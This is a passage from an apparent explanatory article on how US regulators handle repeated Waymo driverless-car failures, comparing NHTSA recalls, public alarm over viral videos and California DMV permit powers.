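The public is more likely to record failures on a busy San Francisco street than at a freeway closure at two in the morning, where only a road crew may be present. The widely shared passenger video from May 2026 showed one car driving through the cones, but Waymo's recall notice listed seven such incidents on 18 May alone, so a regulator relying only on videos would have missed most of them.

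None of this suggests that talk of a car's intentions has influenced regulators. The useful parts of a public account for an investigator are the footage, time, place and number plate, which are the same whether the caption reads "rogue" or "software error". The DMV's finding was about Waymo's operations, and its conditions concern what the cars detect and how they respond. A condition about a car's intentions would have been hard to write.

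### Are recalls enough?

Treating a failure as a defect lets NHTSA act without proving that anyone was careless, and it means there is always a company that has to provide a remedy. Some people in the industry think the word "recall" is already too harsh. Elon Musk complained in 2023 that it was "just flat wrong" for an over-the-air update.

Critics have the opposite worry, that recalls make serious failures look routine. Waymo has filed at least eight since February 2024, and each notice seems to describe a separate repair. A reader has to compare the June and November 2026 notices to see that they concern the same kind of failure and that the first remedy did not fix it. NHTSA is now reviewing the school bus recall because of the same doubt about its remedy. The company also judges whether its own fix is good enough, since NHTSA doesn't normally test a remedy before the cars return to service.

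Bode, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla's driving software as perpetually stuck. He doubts that the inquiry it opened in September 2026, into whether Tesla's Cybercab meets federal safety standards, will go any further. His account is scathing and mostly about one company, so it is weak evidence about NHTSA in general. The agency's investigation of Waymo's collisions with gates and chains did end in a recall, though that took a year and the cars kept running throughout.

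Public alarm can help a regulator with limited staff choose what to look at, since a frightening video lets officials learn of a problem without much work. Public alarm can also push a company to act sooner. Waymo said that it "took public feedback seriously" while working on its freeway fixes. But officials and engineers may end up spending their time on whatever was filmed. A car that tried to pass a police blockade drew millions of viewers, while incidents in closed lanes, where a car could kill a road worker, drew far fewer.

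California's permit powers deal with repeated failure better than either recalls or public alarm. The DMV was judging Waymo's freeway driving as a whole, so it could count the failures together, and it did not have to decide what was wrong with the software. It also put the burden of proof on Waymo, which must now satisfy the department before its cars return to freeways. The new rules would let the DMV immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their driving system. That appears to cover the Waymos still waiting for a closed-lane fix, but the department has left them on ordinary streets, where that danger doesn't arise.

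The order applies only within the state. Waymo voluntarily stopped its freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it can decide when to resume them unless NHTSA or those states intervene.
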